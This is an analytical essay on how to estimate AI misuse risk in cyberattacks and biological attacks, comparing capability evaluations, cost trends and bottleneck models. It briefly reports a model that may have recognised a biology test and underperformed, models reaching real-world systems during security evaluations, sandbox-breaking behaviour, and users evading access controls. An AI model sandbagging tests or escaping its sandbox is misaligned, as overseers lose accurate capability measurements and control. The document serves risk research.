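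Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts what the cases showed. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell how, if at all, the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The viruses and other pathogens already threatened public health, so an interest in them was not suspicious in itself, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help that scientists get in countries where Claude is available.

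Koblentz accepted that the efforts to evade Anthropic's controls could indicate secrecy, which is one possible sign of a weapons programme. But an ambitious virologist in a blocked country has much the same reason to hide their location as a weapons scientist does, so the weapons scientist is probably not much more likely to do it. To judge intent, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Most of that information is not in the conversations with Claude.

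Intent was much clearer in the same report's cases on conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Other users worked on attack drones or on software for suppressing air defences. These cases fit the expectation that people with clear military aims will use AI for weapons they already understand. They are weaker evidence about biological weapons, because a careful biological attacker would try to look like the scientists in the five cases.

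Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic did not say how many of the rest were worrying. None of the five published cases involves an identified terrorist. But Anthropic chose those cases as notable examples, and the search concentrated on state institutions, so neither is evidence of how often terrorists or lone individuals ask for this kind of help.

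## Is AI capability the fastest-changing factor in misuse risk?

Anthropic's biology cases don't show how many people want to cause an epidemic, or whether that number has changed. A defender of capability-centric assessment can accept this and still argue that capability deserves the most attention. Intent and severity may be the main reasons nobody knows how high the risk is, but if they stay roughly the same from year to year, they can't explain why it is rising.

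### Level and change

The argument rests on a property of multiplication. Suppose the expected harm R equals N × P × H. Dividing this year's figure (marked 1) by last year's (marked 0) gives:

R₁ / R₀ = (N₁ / N₀) × (P₁ / P₀) × (H₁ / H₀)

A factor that stays constant has a ratio of 1 and drops out, whatever its value. If only P changes, the risk grows by exactly as much as P does. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so an analyst can add up what each factor contributes to the change:

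log(R₁ / R₀) = log(N₁ / N₀) + log(P₁ / P₀) + log(H₁ / H₀)

In the invented example below, AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%. The number of attempts and the harm per success don't change, but each could lie anywhere within a hundredfold range.

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Harm per success (H) | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
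| Expected harm last year (P = 1%) | $10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm this year (P = 3%) | $30,000 | $3 million | $300 million |
| Ratio | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The high estimate of last year's harm is 10,000 times the low one, because the estimates of attempts and of harm per success each span a factor of 100. The change between the years is only a factor of 3, and all of it comes from P. Severity cancels in the same way in Righetti's model.

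A government still needs to know the level of risk to decide what a safeguard is worth. A factor whose value is unknown may also be changing. An analyst who can't tell whether there are 0.1 or 10 attempts a year would probably not notice if the number doubled.

Total risk is also a sum over different kinds of attacker, and factors cancel only within the product for each kind. The ratio of this year's total risk to last year's is an average of the ratios for each kind, weighted by each kind's share of last year's risk. This is why the total in Righetti's estimate only triples when laboratory success among STEM graduates rises elevenfold. The shares depend on how often each kind of attacker tries, so intent affects even the ratio unless AI helps every kind equally.

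### How fast capability moves

The clearest evidence that AI capability is changing quickly is its falling cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when an ability is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, the period in which only rich attackers can afford one will be short.

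Other estimates differ, but they are all large. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and nearly 25-fold on another. The five benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so none measures hacking or laboratory work. For hacking, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the trend reaches models that cost less than the frontier ones, and that researchers are increasingly worried about them.

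A 13-fold fall in the cost of a benchmark score need not raise P 13-fold, because cheaper AI helps an attacker in proportion to the share of the budget spent on AI. Someone who spends $100,000 on an attack, $1,000 of it on AI, would save less than 1%. A hacker whose only expense is $50 of computing per attempt could make 13 attempts for the price of one. Even 13 may be too high, because failed attempts still cost money and someone may have to check the results. For this reason, one reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score.

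Models are also succeeding at tasks they couldn't do before, which bears more directly on P. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model released in February 2026 fully completed AISI's 32-step cyber range in none of ten attempts, while one released in April did so in six of ten. There is no such series in biology for people working in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial provides a single measurement, for models from mid-2025, which isn't enough to calculate a rate of change.

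### How fast the other factors move

Terrorist violence rises and falls over time. The Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank, counted about 18,000 deaths from terrorism in 2013 and about 33,000 in 2014, when the Islamic State and Boko Haram were expanding. Even in that exceptional year, the number of deaths less than doubled, and the attacks were conventional.

The intent behind rarer attacks could change faster, because one new group can add more risk than all the existing attackers combined. Suppose ten lone attackers each have a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic in a given year, for a total of about 1%. If a cult with money and scientists then appears and has a 5% chance, the total rises to about 6%. No capability evaluation would detect this sixfold increase, because no AI model has changed.

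Adoption by criminals is also rising quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported attacks in 2024 that used or probably used AI, 80 in 2025, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It lists no reports of AI doing attack work itself in 2024, 13 in 2025, and 79 in 2026. The database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from security firms and journalists paying more attention.

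Wider adoption can raise risk even when the models stay the same. If AI triples an attacker's chance of success and 10% of attackers use it, total risk is 1.2 times what it would be without AI. If 50% use it, total risk is twice what it would be without AI, so the rise in adoption increases risk by two-thirds. An analyst who focuses on actors could attribute this increase to the attackers' behaviour, and one who focuses on capability could reply that they adopted AI because it had become good enough.

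Defenders use the same models. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) finds that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. Owners can fix a flaw once they know about it, but attackers can exploit it until it's fixed, so the count alone doesn't show whether P went up or down.

So far, harm to ordinary people has not risen with AI capability. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports no detectable rise between the two surveys in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of check. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, its builders should review it.

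The polls are a weak test of whether AI has made serious attacks more likely, though. They cover three months and leave out attacks on companies. Most cybercrime never needed advanced AI. If attacks that depend on it made up 1% of all incidents and then tripled, the total would rise by 2%, too little for a poll to detect.

The largest sudden changes in misuse risk may come from AI developers' decisions about who can use their models. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that a model enables by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service, lower if the developer vets users, and possibly above 1 if the developer publishes the weights. With their illustrative numbers, a model that can complete the cyber range would need an exposure factor of about 0.015 to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. A developer that restricted public access enough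 to reach that factor would cut the added harm about 67-fold, far more than most estimates of a year's change in anything else. But Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing vetting system is that effective.

Filters also change from one version to the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says its protection is as strong as before, which would mean the earlier filter was mostly stopping harmless requests. If some of the newly permitted requests are dangerous, the risk has risen in a way that testing the unfiltered model wouldn't detect.

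A legal duty to screen orders of synthetic DNA could also lower the risk abruptly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, combining such a duty with protections on AI models cut the median risk estimate to about a third. A law like this mostly lowers risk once, whereas developers release more capable models every few months. Over several years, capability therefore seems more likely to be the main driver of change, especially for cyberattacks. In any single year, a new group or a change in who can use a model could matter more.

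### Does a bottleneck stop the risk from growing?

When an attack's overall chance of success is the product of the success rates at each step, better AI help with one step raises the risk even if most attackers still fail at another. Suppose 10% of attackers succeed at planning and 0.1% of those get through everything else, for an overall success rate of 0.01%. If AI raises planning success to 30%, the overall rate triples to 0.03%, though it stays low because so few attackers get through the other steps. Sceptics often argue that help with one step is irrelevant if attackers still fail at another, and there are three situations in which they would be right.

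Expected harm may be negligible both before and after the change. With one attempt a year, $1 billion of harm per success, and a chance of success that rises from one in a million to three in a million, expected harm rises from $1,000 to $3,000 a year. Spending $1 million a year to prevent that increase would not be worthwhile. But if a success would cost $1 trillion, expected harm rises by $2 million a year, and the same spending could be worthwhile. A low chance of success is therefore less reassuring for attacks that could start an epidemic than for most others.

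Most attackers may already succeed at the step that AI improves. If 80% do, even a perfect AI model can raise the overall risk only 1.25-fold, because improving a step with success rate p can multiply the risk by at most 1/p. Capability therefore can't keep tripling the risk through the same step every year. Further growth has to come from other steps or from more attempts.

The people whom AI helps past one step may also be the ones who fail at the next. Suppose that, of 1,000 attackers, 100 manage the planning and 10 of those also manage the laboratory work. With AI, 300 manage the planning, but the extra 200 couldn't plan without help, and perhaps only two of them can do the laboratory work. Then 12 people succeed instead of 10, so the risk grows by a fifth. It would triple if the extra 200 were as good at laboratory work as the original 100.

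### Weakest links and alternative routes

In the extreme version of that last case, everyone who can do the hardest step can also do all the others. The overall success rate then equals the success rate of the hardest step, which makes this a weakest-link model. If the steps are alternative routes instead, an attacker needs only one of them to work. The table applies all three models to two steps, one where AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30% and one where it stays at 1%.

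| Model | Overall success before | Overall success after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: both steps necessary, success at each independent | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Weakest link: both necessary, anyone who can do the harder one can do both | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Alternative routes: either is enough, success at each independent | 10.9% | 30.7% | 2.8 |

The sceptics' reply is right under the weakest-link model but wrong under the product model. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that reality is somewhere between the two. Successes clustered in the same few people, which would not be expected if the steps were independent. But in a pure weakest-link model, all nine people who managed virus production without AI would have completed the core work, and only five did. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model neglects correlation between the stages of an attack, so it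 may overstate how much an improvement at one stage raises the total.

Resources follow a different rule, because the amounts each step takes add up instead of multiplying. Murray and colleagues describe work led by Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind that defines a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, and then measures how much AI reduces that amount. If one step takes 60% of the effort and AI cuts it by a factor of 13, the effort for the whole attack falls by a factor of only 2.2. Even if that step took no effort, the other 40% would remain. Under the rule that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, 2.2 times as many people would persist to the end.

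All of this assumes that AI helps with something other than the bottleneck. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that the main constraint on cyberattacks with strategic effects has been a shortage of experts, and that AI relieves this shortage. If so, risk rises even under a weakest-link model, until another step becomes the bottleneck.

An attacker may also find a way around the bottleneck. For the first stage of a cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of two methods works, either tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw:

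Chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a and b are the chances that each method works. Suppose an attacker can only exploit flaws, which works 1% of the time. If AI also lets the attacker trick employees 5% of the time, the chance of getting in rises to about 6%, even though the attacker is no better at exploiting flaws. An evaluation that tested only the ability to exploit flaws, the original bottleneck, would miss this sixfold increase.

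A new capability can also matter less when attackers have other routes. If tricking employees already worked half the time, raising the success rate of exploiting software flaws from 5% to 15% would raise the chance of getting in by either route only from 52.5% to 57.5%. Similarly, a new weapon may add little to the harm terrorists can already do with guns and bombs, unless it can kill on a scale that those weapons can't.

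## Why does capability evidence count for more in cyber than in biology?

A capability score is a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than to the risk of biological attacks. In a cyber test, a model can carry out most of an attack by itself, whereas a biological attack requires physical work. Real cyberattacks are also common enough for researchers to check their forecasts, and many people are willing to carry them out. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula, N × P × H, to both domains. They gave illustrative figures for cyber but found too little evidence to do the same for biology.

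### How much of an attack a test covers

The main cyber test in their comparison is AISI's 32-step range, which Folkerts and colleagues (2026) used to test a series of models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed 11 steps on average. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but neither model completed all 32 in any attempt. The table includes later results, along with those from Zero Energy, AISI's harder range.

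| Model | Full completions, 32-step range | Full completions, Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

The Mythos Preview score comes from a later version of the model than the one that finished 3 of 10 attempts. The GPT-5.5 score comes from OpenAI, while AISI counted three completions. With only ten attempts per model, small differences mean little. Two equally capable models would score at least as far apart as 2 and 6 about 17% of the time, but at least as far apart as 0 and 6 only about 1% of the time.

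Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million also improved results on the 32-step range by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A score of 0 out of 10 therefore applies only to the token budget the evaluators chose.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and meant it to stay difficult for some time, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Thesis9, a successful run cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

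Biology has nothing comparable. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that is unsaturated, that several companies have validated, and that covers a whole attack. No biology test met all three conditions. The table lists some of the tests they considered.

| Test | Unsaturated? | Validated across companies? | Covers a whole attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step range (cyber) | Yes, in July 2026 | Partly | From inside the network onwards |
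| Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks (cyber) | No | Yes | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test (biology) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's uplift trials (biology) | Not applicable | No | Nearly, but on paper |

The cyber range doesn't fully meet the conditions either. AISI starts the model inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model could break in. AISI has tested several companies' models, but nobody has independently replicated its results. Cyber tests also saturate quickly. Once models solve a range in every run, it can rank them only by cost and speed.

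Some cyber tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra did worse on the medium challenges (30%) than on the hard ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for models.

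Results in biology have not risen as steadily. Anthropic's uplift trials had shown a slightly larger gain for each of two successive models, but the company judged that the next one, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the dip could be noise, or that the model recognised the test and underperformed.

### Physical steps

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages. Information is the main barrier at only one of them. The others depend mainly on materials, practical skill or getting past institutional checks. Existing tests concentrate on two of the six stages, and the later stages have no agreed test. A model can therefore do very well in biology evaluations while the evaluators learn almost nothing about most of the attack.

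Physical work also slows testing. AISI can run a dozen complete attempts at a cyber range, some of which take a few hours. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks and covered only part of the work.

This difference may shrink, because researchers have begun to connect AI agents to laboratory robots. Anterola and colleagues call the protection from physical barriers "a monitored, time-limited assumption". If robots could do the bench work, a biology test could resemble an attack as closely as a cyber range does. Its results would then be better evidence about P, and P itself would probably be higher.

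### Real attacks to check a forecast against

The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. Because cyberattacks are so common, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) could start from threat intelligence and past cases when estimating the risk from nine kinds of attack without AI. In biology, though, sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that experts have to imagine how often an attacker would succeed at each step.

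Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 cyberattacks of one kind each year and 5% succeed, which is about 42 successes a month. If a risk model predicts that AI will double the success rate, the count should rise to about 83 a month, and researchers would soon notice if it didn't. Now suppose someone attempts a biological attack every two years, with a 1% chance of success. If AI doubled that chance, the average wait for a success would fall from 200 years to 100, so nobody could check the prediction.

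Data on phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords, did not match what capability tests seemed to imply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that several studies had found language models good at writing phishing emails. ChatGPT made that ability widely available in November 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains.

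Free domains seem to have mattered more than writing the emails, which was probably not the bottleneck, although getting a domain is easy and requires no physical work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark that rewards convincing emails measures the wrong skill. Criminals may also just have been slow to adopt the models, and the figures end too early to rule that out.

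The phishing case is evidence against treating a capability score as a risk estimate, but it also illustrates why cyber scores deserve more weight than biology scores. Researchers had real attacks to count, so they could see within about two years that the expected surge had not come. A similar mistake about biological weapons could go unnoticed for decades.

The data on cybercrime are still poor in places. Many victims never report an attack, and one recent estimate of the total annual harm has a 90% interval that spans a factor of ten. Researchers can detect a large change in a common crime more easily than they can measure the harm it causes.

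### Willing attackers

Many criminals carry out cyberattacks, mostly for money, and so do many states. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. By contrast, Righetti's estimates for biology imply fewer than three attempts a year worldwide, and the figures for intent behind those estimates are largely guesswork.

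When there are many attackers, someone will probably use a new capability soon after it becomes available. Attackers who lack access often only have to wait. AISI found that in 2025 models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and that the gap later narrowed. It cautions that this may not hold for the sudden gains since April 2026.

Cyber tests can even provide some evidence about N, because they measure what an attack costs. At the median costs above, and ignoring all other expenses, a criminal who could earn $300 by breaking into a network like Zero Energy would lose $129 with GPT-6 Astra but make $132 with GPT-6.2 Astra. More people would presumably try once attacks became profitable, provided they could get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off. An analyst can learn much less about biological attacks from the cost of computing, because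 few would-be attackers seek profit and most of their costs are for other things.

A model may break into a system without a malicious person directing it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods. These incidents are evidence that models' skills carry over from tests to at least some real systems.

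### What a high cyber score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at Cisco, argue that benchmark scores measure only one of the factors that affect how often attackers will use a capability. Attackers also care whether it saves money, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise and helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible. By these criteria, AI-written phishing emails looked less worrying than they did from the test results alone, because people could already write phishing emails themselves and a phishing operation needs much more than emails.

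Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that researchers have misjudged a threat in this way before. A 2013 paper started a large field of research on images altered so that AI systems misclassify them. By early 2025 more than 7,700 papers on the subject had cited it, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

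Some of their evidence is out of date. When they wrote, attackers mostly used chatbots for basic questions, but reports of AI carrying out attack work itself have since become much more common. In their case study of AI as an assistant to hackers, they rated the risk as moderate after testing models on 100 realistic questions, but none of the questions covered getting into a network or moving between machines. Still, their objection to equating a score with a risk doesn't depend on how good the models are.

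Murray, Quarks and colleagues' estimates support that objection. In their models, AI raises risk by increasing the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and none of these four contributes most across all the scenarios. The nine cyber experts they consulted also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Cyber range results mostly inform the probabilities, where the experts already disagreed less.

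A more specific problem with the ranges is that they have no defenders. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps in 60% of attempts when nobody is watching. If each step carries a 2% risk that a security team will notice and remove the intruder, the success rate falls to about 31%. If the risk is 10% per step, it falls to about 2%. AISI's results are consistent with either case, and a model that knew someone was watching might behave more cautiously.

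An attacker with a 2% success rate would fail in most attempts against any one company, but would still get into about 20 of 1,000 similar networks. Few biological attackers could make nearly that many attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon saturate the ranges without them.

Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways to break in, but also less to search through. So the results could understate or overstate how well the models would do on other networks, even those without a security team.

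### Which steps AI makes cheaper

A single score for hacking ability doesn't show which part of an attack has become easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) tries to connect tests with the resources each stage of an attack requires. The Google DeepMind team examined more than 12,000 cases in which attackers in over 20 countries had tried to use AI. They used these and other records to put together seven typical kinds of attack, and drew on past breaches and expert interviews to find the stages that require the most resources.

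They compare the method to measuring inflation. A statistics office tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, and an evaluator could track the cost of a fixed basket of attacks as models improve. Costs should fall most for attacks that used to take months of expert work, such as finding an unknown flaw, or that required a person to tailor a message to each victim.

The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, of which it solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale and did not give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also found that evaluators focused mostly on exploiting flaws and neglected other stages where models showed promise, such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection.

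Murray, Quarks and colleagues reach a somewhat different answer. Of the 14 types of tactic they considered, AI helped most with getting into the network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. They relied on estimates from experts and from language models playing experts, whereas the other study ran a model on tasks. But if getting in is among the steps that benefit most, AISI misses an important part of the uplift by starting models inside the network.

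The 12,000 cases also cover only the attackers Google identified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was far weaker than current models. AISI says the two Astra models did original security research on Zero Energy, something it had not seen in its ranges before, so the conclusion about breakthrough abilities may no longer hold for the best models.

This seems to fit most real attacks so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen the rise since September. Attackers were using cheap models and existing hacking software to work faster and at lower cost, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. For this kind of crime, the price of an adequate model may matter more than the top score on the hardest cyber range.

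### Counting software flaws

Software companies are finding and fixing far more flaws than before. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Analysts who track exploitation need to distinguish the number of flaws that attackers exploit from the share. Suppose, with invented figures, that recorded flaws double from 50,000 to 100,000 a year and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws then doubles too, from 500 to 1,000. If attackers could still exploit only 500, the share would fall to 0.5%.

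However, a doubling of exploited flaws wouldn't mean that attacks or victims had doubled. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands, or spread the same number of attacks over twice as many flaws. The increase also wouldn't show that AI had helped attackers exploit the flaws, because announcing a flaw can alert attackers to it.

In late November, the NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks. The increase involved familiar weaknesses, so counts of newly recorded flaws would have been a poor way to predict it.

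### AI help for defence

Many of the new discoveries help defenders. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in the operating system's core in a single month. A cyber range measures how well a model attacks an unchanging network, so it leaves out any repairs the network's owners would have made with the same model.

The net effect on risk depends on which side gains more. If AI triples an attacker's chance of exploiting the flaws that remain open but helps defenders close half of them, risk rises 1.5-fold. If defenders close three-quarters, it falls by a quarter. (This treats the flaws as equally useful to an attacker, which they are not.)

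Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to have the advantage because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. Anterola and colleagues assume in their model that AI gives defenders no help, so their figures estimate the harm before any defensive benefit. They admit that this assumption matters most for phishing and other common crimes, which make up about 73% of the extra harm in the model and are where they believe AI defences are most mature.

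The NCSC acted on the Zero Energy result without waiting for a net estimate. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it told organisations that progress in AI models had changed their "risk calculus". A company can respond by fixing known weaknesses, which is worth doing even if the forecast proves too high. A capability score can justify this kind of precaution without supporting a precise estimate of harm.

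### Rare, catastrophic cyberattacks

Capability evidence in cyber has the greatest advantage over biology when the threat is ordinary crime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues put only one of their nine scenarios to a full panel of human experts, and it was ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. These attacks are frequent and their motive is obvious, so an analyst can combine a model's score on a cyber range with plenty of other evidence.

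Few groups have both the wish and the resources to attempt a cyberattack that would black out much of a country, and the damage would depend on physical equipment and on how quickly engineers could restore power. A range might still provide better evidence about P than any biology test does, but there would be few past cases from which to estimate N or H, as with a deliberate epidemic.

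## Do analysts overweight capability because it can be measured?

A developer can score a new model's capabilities within days, but nobody can produce a comparable number for how many people want to start an epidemic. A sceptic may suspect that capability gets so much attention mainly because researchers know how to measure it. That suspicion could be about which research people do or how they use the results.

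The streetlight charge is about research. It holds that researchers run the tests that are easy to run and neglect more important unknowns, like the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. The anchoring charge is about how people use the results. It holds that people shift their risk estimates towards a precise score even when it carries little information. Either charge could be true without the other. If researchers ran only benchmarks but gave each result only the weight it deserved, their research would be lopsided, but their risk estimates could still be reasonable.

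### Which stages do biology tests cover?

Anterola and colleagues matched seven candidate tests to the stages of a biological attack. The table groups their six stages into five rows and adds a newer SecureBio test of whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders.

| Stage | Main barrier | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | Long-form written questions (saturated), protocol questions |
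| Obtaining materials | Physical access and suppliers' checks | A few agent tests |
| Laboratory development | Practical skill | Virology troubleshooting, protocol questions, biological design tasks |
| Two later physical stages | Practical skill and logistics | No agreed test |
| Getting past official checks | Institutions | The DNA-order test, in part |

Six of the seven tests at least partly cover planning or laboratory development. Only Anthropic's uplift trials extend to the last physical stage, and they test that stage on paper.

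*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) gives a reason to think this emphasis is wrong. It divides an attack into six steps and gives each a rough chance of success, which is high for planning and low for making and testing the biological agent. AI can't add much to a step that usually succeeds already, so its effect on the later steps may matter more. The ratings are only illustrative, though, and the high one for forming the wish to do harm is odd, because terrorism scholars would say that very few people ever form it.

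In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg counted the kinds of biological evaluation that developers reported. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of them at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. The developers did almost no testing of hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

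Researchers can also easily count how often a model refuses requests. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test, SPIKE-Bench, in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were.

### Is the coverage changing?

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner 2026), a review posted to the preprint site SSRN in August 2026, describes its main subject as what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. He drew on his notes on benchmarks, uplift trials, screening of DNA orders, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, company safety policies and policy proposals. That list doesn't include research on who might attack or why. The omission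 is consistent with the charge that analysts overweight capability because it can be measured, but it is only weak evidence, since Turner set out to review evaluations.

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, suggest that tests are moving closer to laboratory work. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out several tests he hadn't seen before. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance.

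This simulation comes much closer to testing hands-on skill than a set of questions does. But a simulation can include only the problems its designers thought of, and this one assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it left out the problem of getting access to one. OpenAI also hasn't decided what score would be worrying, so the test can only inform its judgement.

Another new exercise concerned the very start of an attack. Two experts in pandemic science gave a version of the model without safeguards the kind of short, open-ended prompts that an attacker with no specialist knowledge might write. They found the model weak at coming up with new threats.

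Other recent tests show a similar mixture. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. This skill could matter to a novice whose experiment has failed, but someone still has to carry out the experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests for a life-science model, half of which cover knowledge, protocols or troubleshooting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra entirely on computers.

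Developers are testing more kinds of laboratory skill, but mostly through written or simulated tasks, and the later physical stages remain largely untested. Some older tests are also becoming less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks.

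### Would other research be more useful?

The streetlight charge also holds only if researchers could learn more by looking elsewhere. Righetti's risk model gives some idea of the possible gain. If his six inputs are independent, knowing exactly how many biology PhDs would succeed in the laboratory would remove about 9% of the variance in the logarithm of deaths from attacks by PhDs. Narrowing the range for their intent from a factor of 100 to a factor of 30 would remove about 17%. Even a rough improvement in the evidence on intent would therefore improve estimates of the level of risk more than perfect evidence on laboratory skill would. Better evidence on intent would be less useful for estimating how much risk a new model adds.

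However, it isn't clear that anyone outside government could narrow the range that much. Much of the best evidence on foiled plots is probably classified, and more funding for academics wouldn't change that. Researchers can still study court records, and AI companies can count worrying requests, as Anthropic did for state-linked institutions. A regular count that included lone users would take little extra work, though it would miss anyone who hid their purpose well.

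The later physical stages are hard to test for a different reason. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* argues that researchers shouldn't create dangerous pathogens just to check an AI tool's predictions. Safer substitutes might work, but the paper argues that experts probably wouldn't agree on which ones are good enough. Some of the gap in the table would probably remain however much money people spent.

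Uplift trials are also expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which are less convincing than clinical trials but better than theory alone. It argues that people who dismiss benchmarks altogether are demanding evidence that nobody could afford to collect for every new model. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of refusals, adds that ethical constraints limit uplift studies.

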